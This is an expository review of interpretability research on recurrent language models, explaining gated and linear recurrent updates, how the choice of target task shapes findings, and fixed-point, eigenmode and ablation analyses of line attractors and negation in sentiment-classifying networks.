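# Choosing Target Tasks for Interpreting Recurrent Language Models

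## Recurrent language models and the tasks used to explain them

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one token at a time (a token is a character, a word or a piece of a word) and keeps everything it retains of the earlier text in a state of fixed size. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until the output is good, but it does not produce a description of how the network works. Interpretability research tries to describe which quantities the network stores, how each token changes them, and how they lead to the output. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman tracked the internal state of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this early work in its history of the field.

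Before interpreting a network, a researcher has to choose a target task, the task whose performance the explanation should account for. It can be as narrow as labelling a review positive or negative, or as broad as predicting the next token of any text. The choice limits what the researcher can find, because a network uses only the memory and computation that the task requires. For example, studying a network that classifies reviews will probably not show how networks keep track of a plural subject, since classifying reviews hardly depends on it.

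### The recurrent update

Every recurrent network, whatever its task, repeats one step:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is a vector that represents the token at position t, and h_t is the hidden state, the vector that the network passes to its next step. F is the same function at every position. The network has access to earlier tokens only through the hidden state. If the word "not" appeared forty tokens ago, it can affect the current output only if the hidden state is still different because of it.

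In the simplest design, F multiplies the token vector and the old hidden state by two matrices, adds the results and squashes each number into a bounded range. This overwrites the whole state at every step. The design is also hard to train on long texts, because the error signal tends to vanish, or occasionally explode, as it passes back through many steps. The usual remedy is to add gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each token and uses to scale another value. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes the two standard gated designs side by side.

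The LSTM (long short-term memory) keeps a separate memory cell c_t and updates it by

c_t = f_t · c_{t-1} + i_t · (new content)

where the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory survives and the input gate i_t how much new content enters. An output gate then sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) does without the separate cell. Its update gate z_t mixes old and new directly, h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t-1} + z_t · (new content), and its reset gate controls how far the old state enters into the new content. In both designs a value can sit almost untouched for many tokens if the gates are set right, which is what a long review or a long sentence requires.

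Mamba and RWKV are newer families, which Barez and colleagues class as modern recurrent networks. The main difference from the LSTM and GRU lies in what happens to the old state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of Mamba-2, the previous version, as

h_t = α_t · h_{t-1} + γ_t · B_t · x_t

The multiplier α_t lies between 0 and 1, and the layer computes it, along with γ_t and B_t, from its input at the current token alone. In an LSTM or a GRU, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state, so step 500 can't be computed until step 499 is finished. Mamba's multipliers don't depend on that state, so a computer can calculate them all at once and train on a whole text in parallel. The update is also linear in the state, since it only scales the old state and adds to it. This makes a single layer fairly easy to reason about, because whatever a token added to the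 state is scaled by the product of all the later multipliers. If α_t were always 0.9, about 12 per cent of it would remain after twenty tokens. A full model is not linear, because it stacks many such layers with nonlinear steps between them. The simpler update also limits what the model can do. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing on arithmetic tasks that require tracking a changing value, a weakness that Mamba-3 addresses with a richer update.

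*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of RWKV that handles forgetting differently. Its state consists of 64 by 64 matrices, each of which works like a lookup table, where multiplying the matrix by one vector (a key) gives another (a value). Mamba-2-style decay fades the whole table at once. RWKV-7 can also remove part of what is stored under a particular key before it writes a new value there. This update is also linear in the old state and allows training in parallel.

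Most large language models today build on the transformer, whose attention layers keep a record of every earlier token and search it at each step. That record grows with the length of the text, and the computation grows with the square of that length. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size state instead, so it needs no more memory at token 100,000 than at token 10. Lahoti and colleagues cite this saving as the reason for continued work on recurrent designs, and they note that developers have recently put Mamba-2 and a relative, Gated DeltaNet, into large hybrid models that match pure transformers. Some hybrids are mostly recurrent. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, according to Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Balancing Memory Pathways*. A hybrid is not strictly a recurrent language model, since its attention layers can retrieve information that the fixed-size state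 has lost, but explaining it still requires explaining its recurrent layers. Barez and colleagues list basic questions about these layers, such as how a recurrent state stores and updates information, among the field's open problems.

### One label or a probability for every token

A linear map called the readout turns the hidden state into output scores, which give the answer. The tasks begin to differ at this step.

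For a positive-or-negative label, the network computes a single score, w · h_T + b, from the hidden state h_T, only after the last token T. A score above zero means positive. For N labels, *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) writes the N scores as W h_T + b, where each row of the matrix W corresponds to one label. In both cases the training loss depends only on the final output, so earlier hidden states matter only through their effect on that output.

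In next-token prediction, the network assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary at every position. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) writes these probabilities as softmax(W h_t + b), where softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next at each position.

A next-word predictor produces far more outputs than a sentiment classifier. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, trained a sentiment network with a 90,000-word vocabulary on Yelp reviews. These reviews average about 175 words, according to *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The classifier outputs one number per review.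 For an average review, a next-word predictor with the same vocabulary would output 90,000 numbers at each of 175 positions, or nearly 16 million in all, and the hidden state at each position would have to be good enough to produce that position's 90,000 numbers.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used the sentence "This movie is not awesome" as a probe. The simplest way to label it as positive or negative is with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, ignoring word order. "Awesome" has a large positive weight, but "not" cannot reverse its effect, because the total would be the same if the words came in any other order. A recurrent network can do better, and to do so it needs only a running verdict and a short-lived trace of a recent "not". It can discard everything else, including the fact that the text is about a film.

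Predicting the sentence word by word requires much more. After "This", the network has to divide its probability among "movie", "place", "is" and thousands of other words. After "This movie", a singular verb is much more likely than a plural one. After "not", the network should favour an adjective or an adverb, and after "awesome", a full stop or perhaps a comma and a "but". The review's sentiment also helps with prediction, since a reviewer who has just written this is more likely to continue with a complaint than with praise. But sentiment is only one of many useful quantities, and a researcher has to find it among the others.

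### Training tasks and test tasks

A task can become a target in two ways. In the first, the researcher trains a network only on that task, which this report then calls a training task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other recurrent designs to label reviews, then asked how the trained networks did it. Because these networks were trained only to label reviews, a full account of the labelling would in principle be a full account of the network. They found a correspondingly simple mechanism, a line of stable hidden states (a line attractor) along which the network keeps a running estimate of the label.

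The alternative is to take a network already trained on next-token prediction and examine one narrow behaviour in it, a test task. With the film review, the researcher might feed in the sentence, add "Overall, the film was", and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad". Or she might look inside the network for a single unit whose value follows the sentiment of the text. The test deliberately ignores nearly everything else the network has learned.

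Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied lookup in hybrid models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families. Each prompt contained a small dictionary of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and a question about one of them whose answer had to be the next token. The models answered at least 99 per cent of these correctly. The researchers then cut Qwen3.5-9B to its first 24 of 32 layers. Measured above chance, the shortened model kept 94 per cent of its accuracy at lookup but only 47 per cent of its score on six benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense. A nearly complete explanation of lookup could therefore leave out the last quarter of the network.

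The choice of task can reverse which component of a model appears more important. Lee and colleagues disabled either the attention layers or the recurrent layers of a Qwen3.5 model and measured the rise in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the correct text a lower probability. On questions that required retrieving a fact from the prompt, it rose by 5.3 without attention and by 1.5 without recurrence. On ordinary next-token prediction, the rises were 1.3 and 3.7. Testing only retrieval would have made the recurrent layers look less important, but they can matter greatly for retrieval too. Zeng and colleagues found that removing just the earliest recurrent layer reduced lookup accuracy to 5 per cent or less in the models they studied. Disabling parts of a network is a crude method, and the two experiments removed different things, but the role of the recurrent layers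 still seems to depend on the task.

Failing to find an ability also means different things in the two settings. If a sentiment classifier contains no trace of grammatical number, that is probably because training never rewarded it. A next-token network may well have the ability even when a test finds no trace of it, since the prompts may not have required it.

### Reasons for picking a task

The reasons that researchers give, or that their set-ups make plain, come down to a handful:

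- A simple baseline exists: a bag-of-words model labels 93.4 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly, against 95.8 for the best network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues.
- The researcher knows the right answer, most exactly in an invented language like the one Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built, where fixed rules give the score of any text.
- Few quantities need remembering; Aitken and colleagues found that the number depends on the set of labels.
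- The task isolates one ability, which is why Zeng and colleagues preferred lookup to exam-style benchmarks that also draw on knowledge and reasoning.
- Earlier results exist for comparison, as the sentiment studies did for Aitken and colleagues.
- People use models for it: Strobelt and colleagues call next-word prediction "a core task in natural language processing".

Most of these reasons favour narrow tasks, but practical use often favours broad ones. Next-token prediction does poorly on several of the other criteria, because nobody can say in advance how many quantities it needs or what the correct probabilities are for a given English sentence. Researchers have chosen it anyway. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, described it as the usual task for analysing what recurrent networks represent. The studies they reviewed mostly identified what particular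 units or layers respond to, which falls short of explaining how the network arrives at its predictions.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues argued that sentiment classification is not too narrow a task to study, because it is representative of many tasks in which a network must gather relevant information over a long sequence of mostly irrelevant symbols. Networks trained on those tasks might therefore use the same mechanism. This argument has held up reasonably well for classification. Aitken and colleagues found related mechanisms in networks with more than two labels, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) takes the same approach to sorting users' requests by what the user wants. But all of these networks assign one label to a whole text, so they are weak evidence about a network that has to predict every word.

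## Binary sentiment classification

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues at Google Brain and Stanford University studied how recurrent networks label reviews as positive or negative. Their study is probably still among the most complete explanations of recurrent networks trained on real text. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, from January 2026, still cites the line attractor they found as the way such networks classify sentiment.

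### Why they chose sentiment

They call the task a "simple, but longstanding benchmark". Its simplicity was useful because a bag-of-words model already does well on it but misses negation unless it also counts pairs of words. What a recurrent network does beyond counting words therefore seemed to be a small, definite thing to look for. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they describe two-label sentiment as a starting point and say they are already working on other tasks.

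Earlier researchers had mostly studied recurrent networks one unit at a time. A few units track something recognisable, but most don't. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 tokens of a review, they saw no pattern by eye. They instead studied the hidden state as a whole, which is easier with a two-label task. The output depends on a single direction in the state, the readout vector w, so the researcher knows from the start that this direction must matter.

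The line attractor was already a candidate mechanism. Neuroscientists had long used it to explain how a brain might hold a continuous quantity, such as the position of the eyes. A NeurIPS referee for the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues called it perhaps the simplest model of evidence accumulation. Researchers had already found line attractors in networks trained on tasks borrowed from neuroscience, and the referee thought it important that one also appeared in networks trained on an ordinary machine learning task.

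### The networks and the reviews

The study covers four architectures: the LSTM, the GRU, the update gate RNN (a simpler design with one gate) and the plain ("vanilla") recurrent network, which has no gates. The researchers trained each on three datasets and analysed the network that did best on validation data.

The IMDB dataset has 50,000 strongly positive or strongly negative film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 11,855 single sentences from film reviews. The Yelp dataset is the largest, with about 500,000 reviews of businesses. It comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), which turned star ratings into two labels by counting one or two stars as negative and three or four as positive.

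Before looking for a mechanism, Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how much of the available space the hidden states occupied. They recorded every hidden state of the Yelp-trained LSTM on 1,000 test reviews and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM varied along many more directions on the same reviews, so the low dimensionality came from training rather than from the architecture or the text alone.

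In a plot of the two main directions, each review traces a path from near the centre towards one end or the other. Words such as "amazing" and "great" move the state towards the positive end, "bad" and "horrible" move it towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly move it. This looks like a line attractor, but a two-dimensional plot can mislead, so the paper sets out several predictions to test. Stable fixed points should lie along a line that matches the readout. Without input, the state should settle on that line and stay there. Positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions, and the network should add up these pushes along the line.

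### Finding the fixed points

A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the network's update F leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so that F(h*, 0) = h*. For a trained LSTM nobody can solve this equation by hand, so the researchers searched numerically. They defined

q(h) = (1/N) · ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. This is the average squared change per unit when the network takes one step without input. The search starts from a hidden state that the network visited while reading real text. It then adjusts h, with the network's weights frozen, to make q as small as possible. The study accepted a state as an approximate fixed point once q fell below 10⁻⁸, which means that a typical unit moves by less than 0.0001 in a step. At that rate the drift over 175 tokens, the length of an average Yelp review, would stay below 0.02 per unit. Other thresholds gave similar results.

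Repeating the search from many starting states produced about 500 fixed points for each architecture. In the earlier plot, these points formed a thin curve in the direction of the readout vector. Locally linear embedding, which uses the full hidden-state space instead of a flattened projection, also arranged the points along a single coordinate. The paper calls this coordinate θ and scales it from −1 to 1.

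To check whether the network goes near these points, the researchers started it from random states it had visited in the test reviews and ran it with no input. The state always came almost to rest within a few steps, and was often moving slowly from the start. The network therefore spends most of a review close to the line.

An input of zero is artificial, since no word in a review has a zero vector. The researchers also tried the average of all the word vectors instead, and their results did not change. That average was extremely close to zero, so this check was weaker than it sounds. Still, for these networks, zero seems a fair substitute for an uninformative word.

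### Linearising around a fixed point

The fixed points show where the state can rest. To see how words move it, the study replaced the nonlinear update with a linear approximation near each fixed point, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight from close up. If Δh is the distance of the hidden state from the fixed point, the approximation is

Δh_t ≈ J_rec · Δh_{t-1} + J_inp · x_t

The recurrent Jacobian J_rec is a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is how much unit i changes at the next step per small change in unit j now. The input Jacobian J_inp gives the units' sensitivities to changes in the word vector. Both tables depend on the fixed point, so 500 fixed points give 500 pairs.

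In a linear system, unlike in the real network, each word's contribution to the final state does not depend on the other words. Suppose a word x arrives k steps before the end of the review. Its immediate effect on the state is J_inp · x, and each later step multiplies that effect by J_rec, so at the end it contributes J_rec^k · J_inp · x. The final state is the sum of these terms, one for each word.

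Multiplying by the same matrix 175 times is hard to picture. The study therefore split J_rec into modes, each of which consists of an eigenvalue λ, a right eigenvector r and a left eigenvector ℓ. The contribution of the word then becomes a sum over modes:

J_rec^k · J_inp · x = Σ_a λ_a^k · r_a · (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

In each term, the product in brackets is a single number that measures how much of the word's effect on the hidden state enters that mode. The factor λ^k shrinks this effect over the remaining k steps. The right eigenvector is the direction of the remaining effect in the hidden state.

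It may not be obvious why a mode needs two different vectors. Take an invented network with two units and the recurrent Jacobian

J_rec = [1, 0.5; 0, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. One of its modes has λ = 1, r = (1, 0) and ℓ = (1, 1). Now let a word push only the second unit, by (0, 1). After one step the effect is (0.5, 0.5), after two it is (0.75, 0.25), and it goes on towards (1, 0). The word touched only the second unit, but its lasting trace is entirely in the first. The left eigenvector predicts the size of that trace, since (1, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, and the right eigenvector predicts its direction. A word that pushes the state by (1, −1) has a larger immediate effect but no lasting one, because its product with the left eigenvector is zero and the push halves at every step. A researcher who looked only at how far each word moves the hidden state would overrate the second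 word.

### How long a word's effect lasts

The eigenvalue determines how quickly a mode fades. To express this in tokens, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set λ^k equal to the exponential decay e^(−k/τ) and solved for τ, which gives the time constant

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

After τ tokens, about 37 per cent of the original effect remains. Small differences in λ matter a great deal over the length of a review:

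| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant τ | Effect left after 20 tokens | Effect left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 tokens | 98% | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 tokens | 82% | 17% |
| 0.9 | about 9 tokens | 12% | about a millionth of 1% |

If a Yelp review of average length opens with "Delicious", a mode with λ = 0.999 retains most of that word's effect when the network produces its label. With λ = 0.99, the word has about a sixth of the effect it would have as the last word, and with λ = 0.9 it has almost none. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 would preserve the effect indefinitely, and a larger one would make it grow at every step.

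In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The others faded faster, most of them much faster. So although this LSTM has many units, only one mode can carry evidence from the start of an average review to its end without much loss. This agrees with the principal component analysis, which found only a few directions in use.

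This pattern of eigenvalues makes a row of fixed points work as a line attractor. If the state is pushed off the line, the fast modes bring it back within a few tokens, but the slow mode lets it keep any change in position along the line. The paper calls such points marginally stable. The position along the line can then store the running estimate of sentiment.

### Counting words along the line

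For the rest of the analysis, the researchers kept only the slowest mode and treated its eigenvalue as 1. Each word's input projection, ℓ_1 · J_inp x, is then the part of the word's immediate effect on the hidden state that the network will retain. They used the weights of a bag-of-words classifier to select 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. The average input projection was large for positive words, large with the opposite sign for negative words, and close to zero for neutral words. This held at fixed points all along the line.

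The right eigenvector r_1, the direction in which the network adds up these pushes, pointed along the line of fixed points far more closely than random vectors of the same length did. A positive word therefore moves the state from one fixed point towards a neighbouring one, where it stays until the next informative word.

Putting the pieces together shows how close this is to a bag-of-words model. If the only lasting change in the state comes from the slowest mode, each word adds

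(w · r_1) · (ℓ_1 · J_inp x)

to the score w · h_T + b. As long as the Jacobians stay about the same along the line, this number depends on the word alone and not on its position or its neighbours, just like a weight in a bag-of-words model. If the eigenvalue is 0.999 instead of 1, the first word of a 175-word review simply counts a little less than the last.

The researchers write in the paper's discussion that in nearly all cases the network's key activity "is simply counting the number of positive and negative words used". They added this sentence at a reviewer's suggestion, according to their reply, which NeurIPS published. The summary is fair, but "counting" slightly understates the mechanism, because stronger words can move the state further.

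The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, so the line attractor is probably not specific to the LSTM or to Yelp reviews. The plain recurrent network was a partial exception, because its hidden state showed an unstable oscillation on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later also found a line attractor in a GRU trained on an artificial sentiment task, where a single mode again had an eigenvalue very close to 1.

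The line is not uniform, however. A referee of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' paper pointed out that the time constants and the error of the linear approximation differ between fixed points, and that some networks separate positive from negative words better than others. The referee suggested using this variation to find out what makes a network perform well. The comparison might not have shown that networks that separate the words better are also more accurate. On the Stanford sentences, the referee noted, the LSTM and the plain network seemed to rank in opposite orders on these two measures.

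### Running the linear version by itself

A linear approximation that fully explains the network should be able to replace it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues first tested this one step at a time. At each token, they took the LSTM's true hidden state, found the nearest fixed point, and computed the next state with both the full update and the linear one. The two results differed by about 10 per cent of the length of the state vector.

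This test is lenient because it resets the linear version to the true state before every token. When the researchers ran the linear version from its own previous state, the ten per cent error at each step accumulated over 175 steps, and its path moved away from the network's. It also classified much less accurately than the LSTM.

The linearised LSTM may have failed because the network depends on nonlinear steps that the approximation leaves out, or because the approximation is imprecise. The researchers favoured the second explanation, with good reason. A linear model that they trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent less accurate than the LSTM, so the linearised LSTM's poor result probably comes from errors in the approximation. But this doesn't show that the LSTM itself works linearly, and closing the 3 per cent gap may require nonlinear steps.

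Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, treated the problem as a general weakness of the method. A numerical search finds a set of fixed points but gives no rule for which one to use at a given state. Using the nearest is a guess, and the error builds up over long runs, so earlier studies had resorted to predicting a single step. The method also has a theoretical gap, because the theorem that justifies linearising near a fixed point assumes that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, and a perfect line attractor has one that does. Smith and colleagues remark that this has not caused much trouble in practice.

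One proposed method trains two systems side by side: an ordinary recurrent network and a linear system that switches between fixed points. A small network chooses the fixed point for every state, and the training loss penalises any gap between the two systems. The linear system could run through whole sequences without drifting away from the recurrent network. The method has been tested on storing three binary values, on adding up one of two noisy signals, and on recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, but not on text. In the storage task, the joint training also changed the arrangement of the fixed points. Applied to sentiment, the method might therefore give a better explanation, but of a network somewhat different from one trained alone.

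The researchers in the 2019 study also did not remove the slowest mode from a trained network, or shift the state along the line by hand, to see how the label changed. The line's alignment with the readout makes it very likely that position on the line determines the label, but an ablation would have shown how much of the accuracy depends on that position.

### What the accuracy table can show

The appendix of Maheswaranathan and colleagues gives the test accuracy of every network next to that of the bag-of-words model:

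| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB the bag-of-words model beat all four networks, so these scores are no evidence that any of the four gained from using word order. IMDB with these networks was therefore a poor choice of task for studying what recurrence adds to word counting, because there was no advantage to explain. The Stanford sentences are hardly a better choice, since the GRU led by half a percentage point, which would be about 60 sentences even if all 11,855 had been in the test set.

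Yelp is the exception, because the three gated networks beat the bag-of-words model there by 1.7 to 2.5 points, while the plain network fell slightly short of it. In a thousand reviews, the bag-of-words model mislabels about 66 and the GRU about 42, so the GRU makes over a third fewer errors. A mechanism that only adds up fixed word weights does not readily account for this difference.

Two models can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes, so the IMDB scores cannot prove that those networks only count. A network might handle negation correctly but misclassify as many other reviews as it gains by doing so, for instance because it learned poor weights for rare words from a fairly small dataset.

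Word order can still help in labelling film reviews. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, found that adding pairs of adjacent words to simple classifiers gave consistent gains on sentiment tasks. The notebook *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis* lists IMDB accuracies of 86.95 per cent for one standard linear classifier with single words and 89.16 with pairs. Wang and Manning's own classifier reached 91.22 per cent with pairs, more than three points above the best network in the 2019 study. In *nbsvm*, a later reimplementation, mesnilgr quotes the 91.22 figure and slightly improves on it. The trained networks did not turn the information in neighbouring words into higher accuracy. The information that is useful for a task sets only an upper limit on what a researcher will find in a particular network, because how much of it the network learned also depends on the amount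 of data and on the training.

Word pairs and short phrases may also explain the gated networks' lead on Yelp. On Zhang and colleagues' two-label version of the Yelp reviews, a bag-of-words model got 92.2 per cent right and an LSTM 94.7, a gap much like the one in the 2019 table. A linear classifier that counted phrases of up to five words beat the LSTM, with 95.6 per cent. The gated networks' entire gain over word counting might therefore come from recognising short phrases such as "not worth it". If so, even the most demanding of the three datasets requires little more than a running total and a memory of the last few words.

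A larger two-label sentiment dataset might have been a better place to look for a richer mechanism. On the two-label Amazon reviews in the same comparison, with 3.6 million training examples, the LSTM reached 93.9 per cent accuracy and the phrase counter 92.0. The set-ups differ, since this LSTM averaged its outputs over the whole text instead of using only the last hidden state, and the phrase counter was limited to the 500,000 most frequent phrases. Still, the recurrent network did clearly better than counting short phrases, even with only two labels.

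The mechanism that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found is consistent with ignoring word order altogether, and they acknowledged that "it is likely that we have not understood all the dynamics relevant" to the task. They cited the few points by which the gated networks beat the bag-of-words model and speculated that some unknown mechanism detects simple negations such as "not bad". They also said that several modes probably contribute to performance, although they had studied only the slowest. They did not interpret the two modes that last about 100 tokens.

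One of the NeurIPS referees asked for at least a demonstration of what the network does with "not bad", but the paper does not give one. Its main tool is linear approximation, which, around a single fixed point, adds the effects of "not" and "bad" without any interaction between them, so it cannot show one word reversing the other. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took up the problem the following year by studying how a word such as "not" changes the network's response to the words that follow it.

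## Negation and emphasis in sentiment classification

Gated networks did better than word counting on Yelp reviews, but the line attractor did not explain why. In 2020, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo set out to explain the difference. They kept the same task and reviews but studied only contextual effects, in which one word changes how the network processes another, as in "not bad" or "extremely awesome".

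### The shuffling test

To check that the lead came from word order, they scrambled the words of every test review and tested networks trained on ordinary reviews. Scrambling cannot affect a bag-of-words model, but the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 points, to near the bag-of-words score, and the other gated networks lost a similar amount. Scrambling made no real difference to the plain recurrent network, which had never beaten the bag-of-words model on Yelp.

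Shuffling the words lowers the GRU's accuracy by 4 points, which is more than its 2.3-point lead over the bag-of-words model and so puts it below a model that ignores word order. One likely reason is that a misplaced "not" still affects how the GRU processes the words that follow it. The test shows that the gated networks use word order, but it probably overstates how much they gain from it. It also cannot separate the effect of negation from the effects of emphasis, set phrases or position in the review, because shuffling destroys them all at once.

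### A toy language

Nobody can say exactly how much "not" should change the effect of "bad" in a real review, or how many words it should affect. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore built a small language in which they chose the strength and span of such effects themselves. Its ordinary words have values from −2 for words like "awful" to 2 for words like "awesome", with "bad", "the" and "good" in between. It also has two modifiers, words that change how later words count. An intensifier, like "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and a negator, like "not", reverses the sign of the next four. They gave the modifiers different spans because they had seen signs of such a difference in their Yelp analysis.

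Each review consisted of 50 random words. To keep the rules simple, the researchers never placed one "not" within four words of another, or one "extremely" directly after another.

The training also differed from ordinary sentiment classification. The network had to output the running total after every word, and the loss was the squared difference from the correct total. A network trained on Yelp gets one label for a whole review, which doesn't specify the effect each word should have. In the toy language the correct effect of each word is known, so a researcher can check whether "good" after "not" changes the network's output by the correct amount, −1.

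The disadvantage of a toy language is that the network has to learn whatever kind of modifier the researchers designed. The language can show how a recurrent network might implement negation, but a network trained on real reviews may not have the same mechanism. The toy language was useful mainly for working out what to look for.

### "Not good" in the toy language

The rules give each word a different effect depending on what came before it:

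| Word | No modifier | Right after "extremely" | Right after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| good | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| awful | −2 | −4 | +2 |

The GRU trained on this language again had a line attractor, with the running total stored as a position along the line. If the total is 3 and the next words are "not good", the total should stay at 3 after "not", which has no value of its own. "Not" pushes the state off to one side of the line rather than along it. From there, "good" lowers the total to 2, although from the line it would have raised it to 4.

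The state stays off the line for four words after "not". If the text continues with "the the good good", the total goes 2, 2, 1, 2. The first of these two "good"s is the fourth word after "not", so it still counts as −1. By the second, the state has returned to the line and "good" counts as +1 again. After "extremely", the state stays off the line for only one word.

A linear approximation around one fixed point cannot reproduce this interaction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo kept the linear approximation but moved it to the state just after the modifier, h_mod:

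h_t ≈ F(h_mod, 0) + J_inp(h_mod) · x_t

With the input Jacobian computed at this state, the immediate effect of a word on the output is w · J_inp(h_mod) · x_t, where w is again the readout vector. For "good", this effect is about +1 when the state is on the line and about −1 after "not". The approximation is still linear in the new word, and the two words interact because J_inp depends on the state. This dependence is possible in a GRU because it computes its gates from both the incoming word and the old state. In the toy network, the approximated effects were on average about 92 per cent as large as the true ones.

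The researchers then looked for what determined how long each modifier's effect lasted. The recurrent Jacobian near the line had one mode that faded almost immediately, which matched the push from "extremely". A pair of modes that oscillated while fading matched the push from "not". Removing the fast mode from the state eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing the oscillating pair did the same for "not".

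### Finding modifiers in real reviews

For the real reviews, they studied their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp. They didn't start from a list of negators and intensifiers. Instead they fed each of the 10,000 commonest words to the network, starting from the same point h* on the line attractor, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed:

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)

To get one number per word, the researchers squared all the entries of this matrix, added them up and took the square root. Most words scored close to zero, while a few scored far higher. The researchers counted every word that scored above 0.1 as a modifier. This threshold was arbitrary, but their results were not particularly sensitive to it.

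The list included expected modifiers such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". It also included "two", "zero", "poisoning" and "worst", which few people would call modifiers. "Zero" makes sense in a review that gives "zero stars". "Poisoning" may be on the list because it often follows "food", though the researchers don't explain it. Because the search tests one word at a time, it could miss a modifier that needs two words, such as "far from".

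To see what a modifier does, and not only how large a change it causes, the researchers computed w · ΔJ_inp · x for 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words x. This gives the change in each word's effect on the output. They called the row of 200 numbers a barcode. The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" had the opposite effect on both groups.

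When the researchers fed in "extremely" or "not" followed by empty padding tokens, the state left the line and drifted back within 5 to 10 steps.

Next they collected the states the network reached after each modifier and applied principal component analysis, leaving out the direction of the line attractor. Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance. The paper calls the plane defined by these directions the modifier subspace. Negators push the state towards one part of this plane and intensifiers towards another, so the network uses the same mechanism for both.

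The two directions have similar effects on later words but fade at different rates, with mean time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. In the sentence "I would not say that the food here was good", six words separate "not" from "good". At these average rates, about 10 per cent of the effect of "not" would remain in the faster direction and 25 per cent in the slower one when the network reaches "good", so it would probably treat "good" as too positive. The researchers write that modifier effects last for tens of tokens, but after twenty tokens only about 1 per cent would remain even in the slower direction.

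The two rates may help with phrases of different lengths. The words "zero" and "five" push the state only in the faster direction, and their effect on "stars" needs to last for just one word. "Stars" responds strongly to a push in the faster direction but not in the slower one.

The researchers say that the durations agree with human annotators' estimates of how far negation reaches. But they measured the decay on padding, so they can't tell whether a full stop or a "but" ends the effect early. In "I did not wait long. Great food", the effect of "not" should end before "Great". If it only faded with distance, much of it would remain there.

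Maheswaranathan and colleagues' principal component analysis of whole reviews would probably have missed these modifier effects. In the GRU, the excursions after modifiers lie outside the top two principal components. They are short and most words don't cause them, so they contribute little variance even though the network needs them to process "not bad" correctly.

### Removing the modifier subspace

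Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used ablation to test whether the GRU uses the modifier subspace or its state merely moves there after "not". They ran the network on the test reviews and, after every word, removed the hidden state's component in that subspace, this time using the subspace's top three directions. The network could still add up positive and negative words, but it no longer distinguished "This movie is awesome" from "This movie is extremely awesome", or handled "not awesome" correctly. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by about as much as after shuffling. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

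The ablation provides a kind of evidence that the 2019 study lacked, and it also addresses a concern about the toy language. The researchers searched the real network for the mechanism they had found in the toy one, so they might have missed others. If most of the benefit of word order came from other mechanisms, removing three directions should have reduced performance much less than shuffling the words did.

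The two losses could still come from different reviews. Both also leave the GRU below the bag-of-words model. Misplaced negators cannot explain this for the ablation, which removes their effect. The GRU probably learned its responses to single words together with the modifiers, so without them it counts less well than a model trained only to count. If so, the ablation also overstates what context adds.

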